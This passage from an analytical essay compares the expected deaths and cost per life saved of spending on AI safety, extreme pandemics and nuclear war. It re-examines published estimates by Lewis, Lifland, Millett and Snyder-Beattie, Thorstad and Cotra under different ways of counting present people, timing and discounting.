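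*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives the other estimate, which covers attacks by a single person. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.15% to 1%. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

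The 12,000 deaths are about 3% of the 400,000 a year from pandemics like COVID-19, so at this scale it makes little difference which field gets the credit. Many more deaths are at stake where AI might help someone design a new virus, and how they are divided between the two fields could change the ranking. At an average toll of 1 billion, the experts' figures for engineered pathogens alone come to about 102 million expected deaths. If AI caused half of those, and the AI panel had left them out, counting them under AI would lower the pandemic total from 170 million to 119 million and raise the AI total to 387 million.

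Treating a pandemic that AI helps cause as a separate outcome avoids the dispute over whether to count its deaths under AI or pandemics. People in either field can make such a pandemic less likely. The experts in the 2028 study thought that mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and safeguards on AI models would together bring the risk back close to its level without AI. Biosecurity specialists usually work on screening and AI developers on safeguards, but both measures would prevent the same deaths.

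Either field could prevent some of the same deaths, so adding their separate estimates would count those lives twice. Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic has a 1% chance of killing 5 billion people, or 50 million expected deaths. Suppose also that screening would stop half of such attacks, and model safeguards would stop half of whatever attacks remained. Either measure alone would save 25 million lives in expectation, but together they would save 37.5 million because they would stop some of the same attacks. Adding the two separate figures would overstate the benefit by 12.5 million lives.

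## When the catastrophe comes and who is still alive

The forecasts of catastrophe run to 2100, and by then most people alive today will have died of other causes. If only present people count, a later disaster does less harm, because fewer of them are still alive and those who are will be old and lose few years each. This affects the ranking because the three dangers differ in timing. A pandemic or a nuclear war could come in any year, while the danger from AI depends on when someone builds systems capable of a catastrophe, which many forecasters expect within a decade or two.

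### Who counts

Someone who doesn't count all future people could count only the people alive now, the people alive when the catastrophe happens, or the people who will exist whatever anyone chooses today.

Subtracting people born after 2025 from the United Nations' projected population for a later year gives the number of people alive today who will still be alive then. Those born after 2025 will be under 5 in 2030 and under 25 in 2050. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) lists 645 million children under 5 in 2030 and 3.25 billion people under 25 in 2050. The Population Institute's *Estimated and Projected Trends in World Population* (2025) gives total populations near 8.5 billion in 2030 and 9.6 billion in 2050. So about 7.9 billion of today's 8.2 billion people will still be alive in 2030, and about 6.4 billion in 2050.

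People alive today who live to 2100 will be 75 or older by then. The Pew Research Center expects 2.4 billion people aged 65 and over in that year, and Global Issues' *The Profound Rise of the Elderly* (2025) puts those aged 80 and over at 9.3% of the world's population, or about 950 million. The number aged 75 and over is between these two figures, at roughly 1.4 billion.

| Who counts | Deaths if extinction comes in 2030 | Deaths if extinction comes in 2100 |
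|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 7.9 billion | 1.4 billion |
| People alive when it happens | 8.5 billion | 10.2 billion |
| People who will exist whatever anyone chooses | 7.9 or 8.5 billion | 1.4 or 10.2 billion |

The last row has two figures because it is unclear who would exist regardless. A slight change in the timing of a conception produces a different child, and a programme that spends billions of dollars changes the daily lives of a great many parents. One commenter on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* argued that such a programme changes the identity of everyone not yet conceived, so only people alive now are certain to exist. Gregory Lewis, the physician and biosecurity researcher who wrote the post, takes the looser view that an extinction in a hundred years harms everyone alive then, and he excludes only the descendants they would have had.

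On Lewis's looser reading, extinction would be about as bad in 2100 as in 2030. Pew projects a median age of 42 in 2100, up from 31 today, so the average person would have fewer years to lose. But people will also live longer, and Lewis expected the net effect to be small.

If only people alive now count, an official in 2025 finds 1.4 billion people at risk from a catastrophe in 2100, while an official in 2095 finds nearly everyone. If prevention takes fifty years, each generation of officials has a reason to put it off until it is too late. Lewis made a related point in the comments that people in every period would be better off if they all cooperated to protect later generations than if each generation protected only itself. That is a good argument for governments planning decades ahead to count whoever is alive when the catastrophe comes. But counting only people alive now is the stricter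 test, and it changes the ranking more.

### Ten years or a century

Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of killing everyone. That risk could be spread over the ten years from 2025, at 1 percentage point a year, or over a hundred years, at 0.1 percentage points a year.

During the ten-year window, an average of 7.9 billion of the people alive in 2025 are still living, so the expected deaths among them are 790 million. The average for the century is about 3.9 billion, which gives 390 million expected deaths. It assumes that the number of survivors follows straight lines between the figures for 2025, 2030, 2050 and 2100, then falls to about zero by 2125.

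Life-years take one more step. Adding up the number of present people alive in each year, until the last of them dies, gives the total time they have left: about 390 billion years, or 48 years each. A catastrophe destroys whatever part of that total is still to come. In 2030 that would be about 350 billion years, and in 2050 about 210 billion. In 2100 it would be only about 14 billion, since the 1.4 billion survivors would have around ten years left on average. (Global Issues gives a further life expectancy of 11 years at age 80 by then.)

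| A 10% chance of extinction | All within ten years | Spread over a century | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, people alive now | 790 million | 390 million | 2.0 |
| Expected life-years lost, people alive now | 35 billion | 12 billion | 2.9 |
| Expected deaths, people alive at the time | 850 million | 980 million | 0.9 |

An early risk counts two to three times as much as a later one if only people alive today matter, and slightly less than a later one if everyone alive at the time counts. (The bottom row assumes that the population stays near 10 billion after 2100.) A factor of two or three can change the ranking of risks of similar size, but it is well below the eightfold gap between the tournament's experts and superforecasters in their estimates of extinction risk from AI.

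The survivor numbers are more certain than most population forecasts. The United Nations names the number of births as one of the main sources of uncertainty in its projections, and births after 2025 cancel out of the subtraction. Mortality could still change the numbers. If medicine improved much faster than the UN assumes, as some people hope it will with advanced AI, more of today's people would be alive in 2100 and would have more to lose.

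### Lewis's estimate

Lewis's 2018 post was an early attempt to estimate the value of reducing extinction risk when only people alive today count. He started with a population of 7.6 billion, a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, each person would lose 32.5 years on average, for a total of 247 billion life-years.

He then assumed a 1% chance of extinction over the century, the same in every year, which is 0.01% a year. He also assumed that a project costing $1 billion a year would remove 1% of the risk. This is a relative cut, so the annual risk falls from 0.01% to 0.0099%, or by one in a million. The project therefore saves about

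247 billion life-years × 1/1,000,000 = 247,000 life-years

for each year's $1 billion. Lewis reports a slightly larger reduction in risk, 1.3 in a million, and about 330,000 life-years. At least part of the difference comes from the way he entered his guesses. As a commenter worked out, he had given the 1% as a range from 0.5% to 2%, and the average of that range is above 1%.

Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives about $3,000 per life-year. But Lewis reports a mean cost of $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. He doesn't explain the gap, and the most likely cause is that his software divided before it averaged. It drew many random values from the ranges, worked out the cost per life-year for each draw, and then averaged those costs.

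Suppose a $1 billion project is equally likely to save 600,000 life-years or 60,000. It saves 330,000 on average, and dividing the cost by that average gives about $3,000 per life-year. But the cost per life-year is about $1,700 in the good case and $16,700 in the bad one, and averaging those two figures gives about $9,200. The bad case dominates this average because the cost per life-year is much higher when the project saves few life-years.

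A donor who wants to save as many years of life as possible should use the cost of $3,000 per life-year. Funding a hundred such projects at $1 billion each would save about 33 million life-years for $100 billion, or about $3,000 each, however unevenly the successes were spread across the projects. Lewis's assumptions therefore support a case about three times as strong as his headline figure does.

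His estimate of life-years is probably too low as well. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives UN figures by age group for 2026, which imply a mean age of about 34, not 38. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts life expectancy at birth at 73.3, and subtracting the mean age leaves 39 years. Even that understates the loss, because the same subtraction gives an 80-year-old a negative number of years to live. With 390 billion life-years at stake instead of 247 billion, the cost falls from about $3,000 to $1,900.

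Lewis thought that about $10,000 per life-year compared well with extra spending on health care in rich countries but badly with the best global health charities. The charities are still better value after the corrections. Another commenter estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets, saves a life for $3,000 to $7,000 or more. If a child saved that way lives another 60 years, a life-year costs roughly $50 to $120.

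The biggest question about the model is how long the spending lowers the risk, which matters far more than any assumption about population. In Lewis's version, $1 billion lowers the risk for a single year, and the next year needs another $1 billion. One reader took the $1 billion as a one-off payment that lowered the risk for the whole century, and got about $40 per life-year, a hundredth of Lewis's figure. But that reader counted the full 247 billion life-years as lost whenever the catastrophe came. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, on average only about 31% of present people's life-years are still to come when the catastrophe happens, so the cost rises to about $130 per life-year.

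Delay also raises the cost of saving a life-year. If the same project started ten years later, people alive today would have about 80% as many life-years left as they have now, and Lewis's estimate would rise from $9,200 to about $11,500. A commenter who recalculated with everyone ten years older got $12,000.

Lewis warned that the risk is probably lower now than it will be later in the century, which makes spending now less valuable than his model suggests. If this year's risk were a quarter of the century's average, a life-year saved this year would cost four times as much. The risk from AI, however, may now be higher in the near term than later. If the century's whole 1% risk fell within the next ten years, the annual risk would be 0.1%, ten times Lewis's figure, and on his other assumptions a life-year saved in that period would cost a tenth as much.

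### Discounting

Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it comes. At an annual rate d, a benefit that arrives in t years is worth 1/(1 + d)^t times as much as the same benefit today. American regulators have long used rates of 3% and 7%.

| Value today of averting one death | In 10 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| At 3% a year | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| At 7% a year | 0.51 | 0.03 |

At a 3% discount rate, a government would value averting one death 10 years from now about as much as averting three deaths 50 years from now. At 7%, it would take 15 deaths averted 50 years from now to match one averted 10 years from now, and a death averted 50 years from now would count for about a thirtieth of one averted today.

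It makes sense to discount money, because a dollar invested now grows and future people will probably be richer and value an extra dollar less. It is harder to justify giving a death less weight because it comes later. For people alive today, a count of the years of life lost already includes part of the difference, because someone aged 30 now loses far fewer years by dying in 2076 than by dying in 2030. A discount rate that also allows for the chance of dying of something else first would count those other deaths twice.

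Jeff McMahan's time-relative interest account gives another reason to care less about distant losses. It holds that death is worse for someone the more closely their present self is connected, through memory and character, to the future they would lose. A 20-year-old has only a weak connection to the person they will be at 70. McMahan has been reluctant to say how fast the connection fades, but one of Lewis's commenters guessed about 2% a year, which would act much like a 2% discount rate. Lewis doubted the effect would be large, since most people feel continuous with themselves from about 15 onwards.

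### AI's date against yearly risks

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by nearly two decades, partly because they define it differently. In July 2026 the Metaculus forecast was October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The institute set a demanding standard, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A catastrophe could come before AI meets either standard, or some time after.

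The next table shows how much a given amount of risk counts compared with the same risk today. It puts all the AI risk in one year, either 2033 or 2050, and spreads the pandemic and nuclear risk evenly from 2025 to 2100.

| Timing of the risk | Present lives | Present life-years | Present lives at 3% | Present lives at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe in 2033 | 94% | 84% | 74% | 54% |
| AI catastrophe in 2050 | 78% | 53% | 37% | 14% |
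| Equal risk each year to 2100 | 62% | 41% | 30% | 17% |

If the AI catastrophe comes in 2050 instead of 2033, AI's weight falls by a sixth in lives and by more than a third in life-years. If lives are discounted at 3% a year, the same delay halves AI's weight. At 7%, it cuts the weight by almost three quarters, to below that of a yearly risk, because some pandemics and wars would come in the next few years and be discounted less.

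Applying the first two columns to the tournament's forecasts tests whether the ranking changes because AI catastrophes are expected sooner. The earlier totals assumed that catastrophes short of extinction kill 1 billion people on average. To count only people alive today, it makes sense to hold the share of the population killed at about 12% and to assume that AI catastrophes, nuclear wars and the larger pandemics kill people of all ages at the same rate.

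Pandemics like COVID-19 need a separate estimate because they mostly kill old people. Nearly everyone who will be old in the next fifty years has already been born, so perhaps 25 million of the 30 million expected deaths from such pandemics would be among people alive now. But each victim loses fewer years of life, assumed to be 12 in the table.

| Expected losses to present people by 2100 | Superforecasters: lives | Superforecasters: life-years | Experts: lives | Experts: life-years |
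|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, if the risk falls in 2033 | 46 million | 2.0 billion | 314 million | 13.5 billion |
| AI, if the risk falls in 2050 | 38 million | 1.2 billion | 262 million | 8.6 billion |
| All pandemics | 44 million | 0.9 billion | 111 million | 3.0 billion |
| Nuclear weapons | 28 million | 0.9 billion | 74 million | 2.3 billion |

On the superforecasters' figures, pandemics ranked ahead of AI by about a quarter before adjusting for timing. If the AI risk falls in 2033, the two are about level. If it falls in 2050, pandemics rank ahead again, but the margin is too small to be reliable. Counting life-years puts AI first in both cases, mainly because victims of pandemics like COVID-19 lose so few years each. On the experts' figures, AI ranks first on every measure, by at least two to one.

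The 2033 row combines one group's probabilities with another's dates. The superforecasters' estimate of the danger is low partly because they expect AI to advance slowly. If they expected general AI in the early 2030s, they would probably raise their estimate, because more of the danger would fall before 2100. Their median chance of extinction rose more than fourfold when they assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070. By contrast, moving the same AI risk from 2050 to 2033 adds about a fifth to the present lives at stake and a little under 60% to the life-years. An earlier date for advanced AI therefore raises the rank of AI safety mostly because it makes a catastrophe this century more likely, and much less because more of today's people would still be alive.

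## What a further dollar buys in each field

Ranking the three fields also requires r, the share of a risk that one more dollar removes. Nobody has measured r for AI, extreme pandemics or nuclear war, because nobody can count the catastrophes that spending prevented. The published figures are guesses, and several are based on the same earlier one.

### Lifland's estimates

In 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland set out to test the claim, made by Alexander and Nanda among others, that the case for existential risk work doesn't depend on future people. He found it suspicious that the same work should win whether or not the unborn count. So he estimated the cost of saving one life among people alive today:

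cost per life = cost of removing 1% of the risk / (1% × probability × deaths)

| Field | Cost of removing 1% of the risk | Probability this century | Deaths | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $3 billion ($100 million a year for 30 years) | 10% | 8 billion | $375 |
| Pandemics | $250 billion | 3% | 8 billion | $104,167, which he lowered to $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion | 40% | 5 billion | $1,250 |
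| Bed nets and similar charities | n/a | n/a | n/a | $4,500 |

The 10% and 3% figures are Ord's. Lifland thought each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten to a hundred, so he treated the fields as roughly equal. He concluded that a strong preference for existential risk work probably requires caring about future people. But the table ranks AI first, and the inputs behind that ranking need checking.

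The pandemic source estimates a cost of $104,167 per life saved. Lifland noted that the source calls this estimate conservative. He allowed for a cost 10 to 100 times lower and used the low end, about $1,000 per life, reasoning that work against the worst pandemics also prevents smaller ones, which are far more likely. At that rate, removing 1% of the pandemic risk would cost $2.4 billion, slightly less than his figure for AI.

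Lifland had no tractability estimate for nuclear war, so he meant to reuse the pandemic one. But he put the cost of removing 1% of the risk at $25 billion, while the source for the pandemic estimate gives $250 billion and his own final pandemic figure implies $2.4 billion.

He based the 40% on 80,000 Hours' range of 10% to 85% for any nuclear war in the next hundred years, but the 5 billion deaths come from Rodriguez's work on a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. A war in which India and Pakistan exchanged a few warheads would count towards the 40% but would kill far fewer than 5 billion people. Ord's 5% for a full-scale war fits that death toll much better.

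The next table uses one price for all three fields, $25 billion per 1% of the risk, and then replaces the 40% with Ord's 5%.

| Cost per present life saved | Lifland's figures | $25 billion per 1% in every field | The same, with a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $375 | $3,125 | $3,125 |
| Pandemics | $1,000 | $10,417 | $10,417 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $1,250 | $10,000 |

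If removing 1% of the risk costs the same in every field, nuclear war moves into first place. Correcting its probability puts AI back in front by about three to one. That is the ratio of expected deaths on Ord's figures, because equally tractable fields differ only in size. AI's lead in Lifland's own table therefore depends on the guess that $3 billion removes 1% of AI risk. If it took $8 billion, AI and pandemics would tie at $1,000 per life.

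Even the three-to-one lead depends on the assumption that every AI takeover kills everyone. If 30% do and the others kill nobody, the cost for AI safety rises to $10,417, the same as for pandemic prevention.

Lifland also ignored timing, as one reader pointed out. If the AI risk comes in 2033 and the other risks are spread evenly until 2100, about 94% of people alive today would still be alive to face the AI risk, and about 62% to face the others. The last column then becomes about $3,300 for AI, $16,100 for nuclear war and $16,800 for pandemics, so AI's lead grows to about five to one.

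Lifland's table also put existential risk work in general at $125 to $1,250 per life, based on a proposal for a fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of risk removed. Another reader objected that a funder's willingness to pay that price does not show that anyone can deliver the reduction for it. The proposal's originator added that some of the projects behind it were refuges and similar measures, which would save few people alive today.

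### The source of the AI guess

Lifland took the $100 million a year from an old 80,000 Hours article on AI. He wasn't sure whether "1%" there meant a relative cut in risk or a full percentage point, and chose the relative cut as more reasonable. A full percentage point would have lowered his cost per life to about $38. He also guessed that the spending would last 30 years. If the danger comes in the early 2030s, most of that money would arrive too late to help.

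In an early version of the article, Robert Wiblin put annual funding at about $10 million, around 2017, and thought that "a doubling of effort" would reduce the risk by around 1%. By that estimate, an extra $10 million a year would buy the same reduction in risk that Lifland priced at $100 million a year. The two figures are consistent if 80,000 Hours later updated the funding figure and kept the rule about doubling, though Lifland doesn't discuss this.

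Wiblin based the article on interviews with several researchers and funders, including Nick Bostrom, Jaan Tallinn and Nate Soares. Nearly all already worked on the problem or funded work on it, so they were more likely than outsiders to think it could be solved. Lifland had heard much higher estimates of tractability from people in the field and discounted them, partly because believing in their work helps them keep going. He leaned towards more pessimism than 80,000 Hours.

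Wiblin also wrote when fewer than 100 people worldwide worked directly on AI safety, and he expected quick progress because the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. The field now has far more people and money, so even a correct figure for 2017 would be a poor guide to what a dollar buys today.

### The pandemic model

The $250 billion in Lifland's pandemic estimate comes from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). They started from a World Bank estimate that bringing human and animal health systems worldwide up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Allowing for cheaper maintenance and occasional upgrades, they estimated that a century of this protection would cost $250 billion.

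They assumed that the same systems would cut deaths from bioterrorism and biological warfare by 20%. They assumed a cut of only 1% in the risk of human extinction, because anyone who designed a germ to kill everybody would probably design it to defeat medical defences. The 1% is deliberately cautious and not based on data.

Their formula for the cost of saving a year of life is

C / (N × L × R)

where C is the $250 billion, N the expected number of such events in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the share of the risk removed. They estimated N for extinction in three ways.

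The survey at the 2008 conference gave estimates of 0.05% for natural pandemics and 2% for engineered ones. Another estimate started from laboratory accidents with viruses that scientists had made more dangerous. A risk assessment had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that such an accident in the United States would cause a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, multiplied it by four to cover other countries, and assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would end in an existential catastrophe.

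They also extrapolated from the death tolls of past attacks and wars. In the records of chemical and biological terrorism, attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common. If that pattern holds for attacks far deadlier than any so far, about 1 in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed one attack a year and a one in ten chance that an attack that deadly would eventually lead to extinction. A similar calculation for wars gave a somewhat lower risk.

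| Source of the risk estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year, all future generations | Cost per life-year, 1% discount rate | Cost per life-year, 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $770 to $30,000 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Laboratory viruses | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $190,000 to $9.7 million | $330,000 to $16 million |
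| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $110,000 to $310,000 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie include the discounted columns for policymakers who care mainly about people now alive or soon to be born. Rich countries commonly consider anything below $100,000 per year of healthy life a reasonable price. Of the three sets of figures, only the survey's falls below that threshold. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the dividing line at an extinction risk of about 0.01% a year, or 1% a century. Ord's 3% is above that line, while the superforecasters' 0.01% for engineered pathogens by 2100 is about a hundredth of the 1% line.

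Discounting is a rough way to leave out future generations. A population of 10 billion that lasts indefinitely has about 1 trillion discounted life-years ahead of it at a 1% rate, and about 200 billion at 5%. People alive today have about 390 billion life-years left. A 1% rate therefore still counts many people who haven't been born, and a 5% rate gives less weight to the later years of people already alive.

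A stricter count treats extinction as equally likely in every year of the coming century, in which case it destroys on average about 120 billion of the 390 billion life-years. With Ord's 3% risk estimate, removing 1% of the risk saves 36 million life-years at about $6,900 each. With the conference survey's range, the cost per life-year is between $10,400 and $417,000. Lewis's average of $9,200 per life-year is close to the lower figures, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because he took his tractability estimate from Millett and Snyder-Beattie.

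Their cost estimates also skip everything between attacks that kill 100,000 people and extinction. This gap hardly matters to longtermists, but it contains most of the people alive today whom the spending would save. Pandemics the size of COVID-19 kill about 400,000 people a year on average. If better health systems prevent 20% of those deaths, they save 8 million lives over a century. Removing 1% of Ord's risk from engineered pandemics saves another 2.4 million. At a cost of $250 billion, saving these 10.4 million lives works out to about $24,000 per life.

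Including smaller pandemics therefore justifies dividing the $104,167 cost per life by about four, whereas Lifland divided it by a hundred. Even if the health systems also removed 20% of the risk from engineered pandemics, the cost would only fall to about $4,500 per life. To reach $1,000, the money would have to fund something much cheaper or more effective than general health systems. Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought such projects existed, and they may well exist, but their model doesn't estimate the projects' cost per life.

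### Thorstad's criticism

The low costs in the model's undiscounted column depend on humanity surviving for more than a million years once it avoids extinction by disease. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that people saved from a plague could still die in some other catastrophe, a danger he calls "background risk".

Suppose the total risk of extinction is r in every century, and biological risk makes up b of it. A population of 10 billion lives through 1 trillion life-years each century, if it survives. Cutting b by 1% in the present century alone then adds

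1 trillion × 0.01b / r

life-years in expectation. With b at 2% and r at 20%, it adds 1 billion life-years, at $250 each. Without background risk, Millett and Snyder-Beattie had 12.5 cents.

| Source of the risk estimate | Original cost per life-year | Thorstad, 20% total risk per century | Thorstad, 1% total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $0.125 to $5 | $250 to $1,000 | $13 to $50 |
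| Laboratory viruses | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
| Past attacks and wars | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Thorstad compares these with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. Nearly all his revised figures are worse than that.

His survey row lists the lower risk estimate as 0.5%, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie give 0.05%. This copying error makes his case look weaker than it is. With the correct figure, the upper end of the range is $10,000 per life-year at 20% total risk and $500 at 1%.

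The usual reply is that the danger may be temporary. If the risk is 10% a century for three centuries and then disappears, the total risk is 27.1%. Cutting biological risk from 1% to 0.99% in this century alone lowers that total by about 0.008 percentage points, so most of the 0.01-point cut carries through to the long-term future. Defenders of this view expect humanity to settle other planets, or AI to bring the risk down permanently. Thorstad accepts that his criticism is weaker if they are right. He also thinks low fertility may make the future population far smaller than longtermists assume.

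His criticism barely changes the present-generation count, because most people alive today would die within the century anyway. A 20% chance of some other catastrophe over the century would reduce the benefit by at most about a fifth. The criticism does shrink the gap between the two ways of counting. In the original model, survival is worth about 25,000 times as many life-years as present people have left. With a 20% risk in every century, it is worth about 13 times as many.

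### Later money buys less

Good funders usually support the best projects in a field first. A reader from 80,000 Hours told Lifland that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk is probably very cost-effective, but that donors and governments will probably spend at least tens of billions over the next few decades. An extra donation comes at the end of that spending, where he guessed returns are 10 to 100 times lower. He thought the first percentage point of existential risk might cost $10 billion to remove and the next more than $100 billion.

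Lifland was less sure, because AI safety researchers don't yet agree on basic methods and the field may not have any easy early wins. He also couldn't tell whether the work so far had done more good than harm. The other reader conceded that returns might increase over the first $100 million or 100 people, since researchers need colleagues, but he still expected them to be logarithmic after that.

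In a logarithmic pattern, each doubling of spending removes the same share of the risk:

share of the risk removed = k × log₂(S / S₀)

Here S₀ is present yearly spending, S is the new level, and k is the share of the risk that doubling spending removes. If k is 1%, raising spending from $10 million to $20 million a year removes 1% of the risk. The next 1% costs another $20 million a year, the one after that $40 million, and the tenth more than $5 billion.

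Wiblin's estimate is for a doubling of effort. If it still holds, the cost of removing 1% of the AI risk has grown as fast as the field's budget.

### Current spending

The main donors to AI safety gave about $566 million in 2025, according to a table compiled by Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million of that. Longview Philanthropy gave $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave $35 million.

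For 2026 the same table adds up to about $1.85 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, and $200 million from Longview. Some grants are counted twice because funders give to one another. The forecasts are also rough. The notes in Manifund's *AI safety funder bulletin* (July 2026) describe estimating Longview's giving by doubling its total for the first half of the year, which would make about $350 million, not $200 million. The totals leave out governments and AI companies' own safety teams.

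More money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff hold about $370 billion for philanthropy, enough to give $37 billion a year, according to the technology news site TNW. Most of that would go to other causes. *AI safety philanthropic capital* estimates that AI safety, strictly defined, would get $6.84 billion a year, with a jump in 2028. Nearly all of this money depends on the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could shrink quickly.

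The next table applies Wiblin's rule to each of these budgets, keeping Lifland's other assumptions of 30 years of spending, a 10% risk and 8 billion deaths.

| Yearly spending on AI safety | Cost of the next doubling over 30 years | Cost per present life saved |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (about 2017) | $0.3 billion | $38 |
| $100 million (Lifland's figure) | $3 billion | $375 |
| $566 million (2025) | $17 billion | $2,100 |
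| $1.85 billion (expected in 2026) | $56 billion | $6,900 |
| $6.84 billion (possible later) | $205 billion | $25,700 |

At the 2026 budget, the rule behind Lifland's $375 gives a cost eighteen times higher, which is worse than bed nets. These are averages over a doubling of the budget, and the next dollar does about 30% better. If the money only has to last ten years because the danger comes early, the costs fall by two thirds. But the blog The Counterfactual argues that philanthropists can't spend billions well just by enlarging existing fellowships and research groups.

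Total funding is harder to estimate for the other two fields. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* gives one of the few current figures for biosecurity. SFF gave roughly $34 million in 2025, of which 86% (about $29 million) went to AI and 7% (about $2.4 million) to biosecurity. A single fund with a strong interest in AI is weak evidence about all donors, but if they all split their money the same way, $1.85 billion for AI would correspond to about $150 million for biosecurity.

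Private support for nuclear risk reduction has been small for years. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the field's largest private funders, announced in 2021 that it was leaving the field. Governments do most of the work on nuclear risk through diplomacy, arms control and the security of their own weapons, and it is hard to tell how much of their spending on these makes a large war less likely.

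### Neglectedness

If a doubling of spending removes the same share of the risk in every field, the next dollar saves lives in proportion to

expected deaths / present spending

With 8 billion people alive, Ord's figures give 800 million expected deaths from AI and 240 million from engineered pandemics. On those figures, the next dollar saves more lives in biosecurity if biosecurity spends less than 30% of what AI safety does, which is about $560 million a year at the 2026 AI safety budget. The threshold for nuclear war is almost the same. If biosecurity gets only $150 million, a further dollar there saves nearly four times as many lives as one in AI safety.

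Whether a further dollar does more in AI safety or pandemic prevention depends on how much existing spending protects against extreme pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie reported that the US federal government expected to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017. If all of that worked against extreme pandemics, biosecurity would be by far the more crowded field, and AI safety would rank ahead by more than 20 to 1. But much of the money goes to ordinary outbreaks and preparedness, and only part of it would help against a germ designed to defeat medicine. Nobody has established how large that part is.

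In October 2025 Ajeya Cotra, then an AI researcher at Open Philanthropy, argued that many generalists in AI safety and policy should move to biosecurity. By generalists she meant people who are good at research, operations and getting things done but are not machine learning specialists. She still thought AI was the far more important problem, putting the existential risk from AI at 20% to 30% and the biological risk at 1% to 3%. But she thought biosecurity was much more neglected and had straightforward work that could "take a big bite out of the problem". She thought such work was much harder to find in AI, outside technical safety research.

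Her midpoints put AI's risk at about 12 times the biological risk, so under the rule above a dollar does more in biosecurity only if that field spends less than a twelfth as much as AI safety. SFF gave AI safety almost exactly 12 times as much as biosecurity. On those numbers the next dollar does about equally well in either field, but Cotra's advice was about people, not money. A mechanical engineer with no talent for machine learning may contribute much more to a team that builds air sterilisers than to one that writes AI policy.

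One commenter on Cotra's figures asked whether the biological risk included catastrophes that AI helps to cause. Cotra, who had largely taken the figure from a colleague in biosecurity, thought it included people using AI to make weapons but not a rogue AI using a pathogen to take over. Defences against disease would also help against such an AI, so leaving that case out somewhat favours AI in the comparison. Another commenter saw little evidence that biology posed an existential risk at all. The reply cited mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells, which immune systems might fail to recognise.

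Her percentages also leave out pandemics short of extinction but include AI takeovers that people survive, which favours AI further in a present-generation count.

### Projects with known costs

Cotra named three kinds of project: detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing sterilisation technology. A detection system could sequence genetic material in samples from many places and look for unfamiliar sequences that are spreading, to find a new germ before doctors know what symptoms to look for. Masks and suits would let the people who run power, water and food supplies keep working during an outbreak that has no vaccine. Sterilisation kills germs in the air or on surfaces, often regardless of type.

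Cotra gave no costs, but invented figures can show how little such a project would need to achieve. A $10 billion stockpile that cut the expected deaths from engineered pandemics by 5% would save 12 million lives at about $830 each. Masks block most airborne germs by the same mechanism, including new ones, so engineers can test at least part of the claim. Shulman and Thornley price a package of real programmes for the United States in their government cost-benefit test.

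Millett and Snyder-Beattie give actual costs for two other measures, including the World Bank's plan for health systems, at $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year. Counting only pandemics the size of COVID-19, the plan would save 80,000 lives a year if it prevented 20% of them, at $24,000 to $43,000 per life. This estimate leaves out the large financial losses those pandemics cause and their disruption of schooling and medical care.

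The other measure is much cheaper. In 2017 a staff of three supported the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, on less than $1 million a year. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million and more than 450 posts. Giving the biological treaty the same budget would cost about $7.6 billion more over a century. To match Lifland's figure of $4,500 per life saved by bed nets, the extra money would have to save 1.7 million lives, about 0.7% of the expected deaths from engineered pandemics on Ord's figures.

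Properly staffing the Biological Weapons Convention could plausibly reduce the risk of a deliberate pandemic, but it might also achieve nothing. The treaty came into force in 1975, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, ran a biological weapons programme until 1992. More staff would help only if governments also let them inspect.

Smallpox eradication is the one proven success on this scale. It cost less than $300 million, or roughly $1.5 billion in 2017 dollars, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie say it probably saved millions of lives. At 2 million lives, that would be $750 per life. But smallpox was a known disease with an effective vaccine, and an engineered pandemic might involve an unknown disease with no vaccine.

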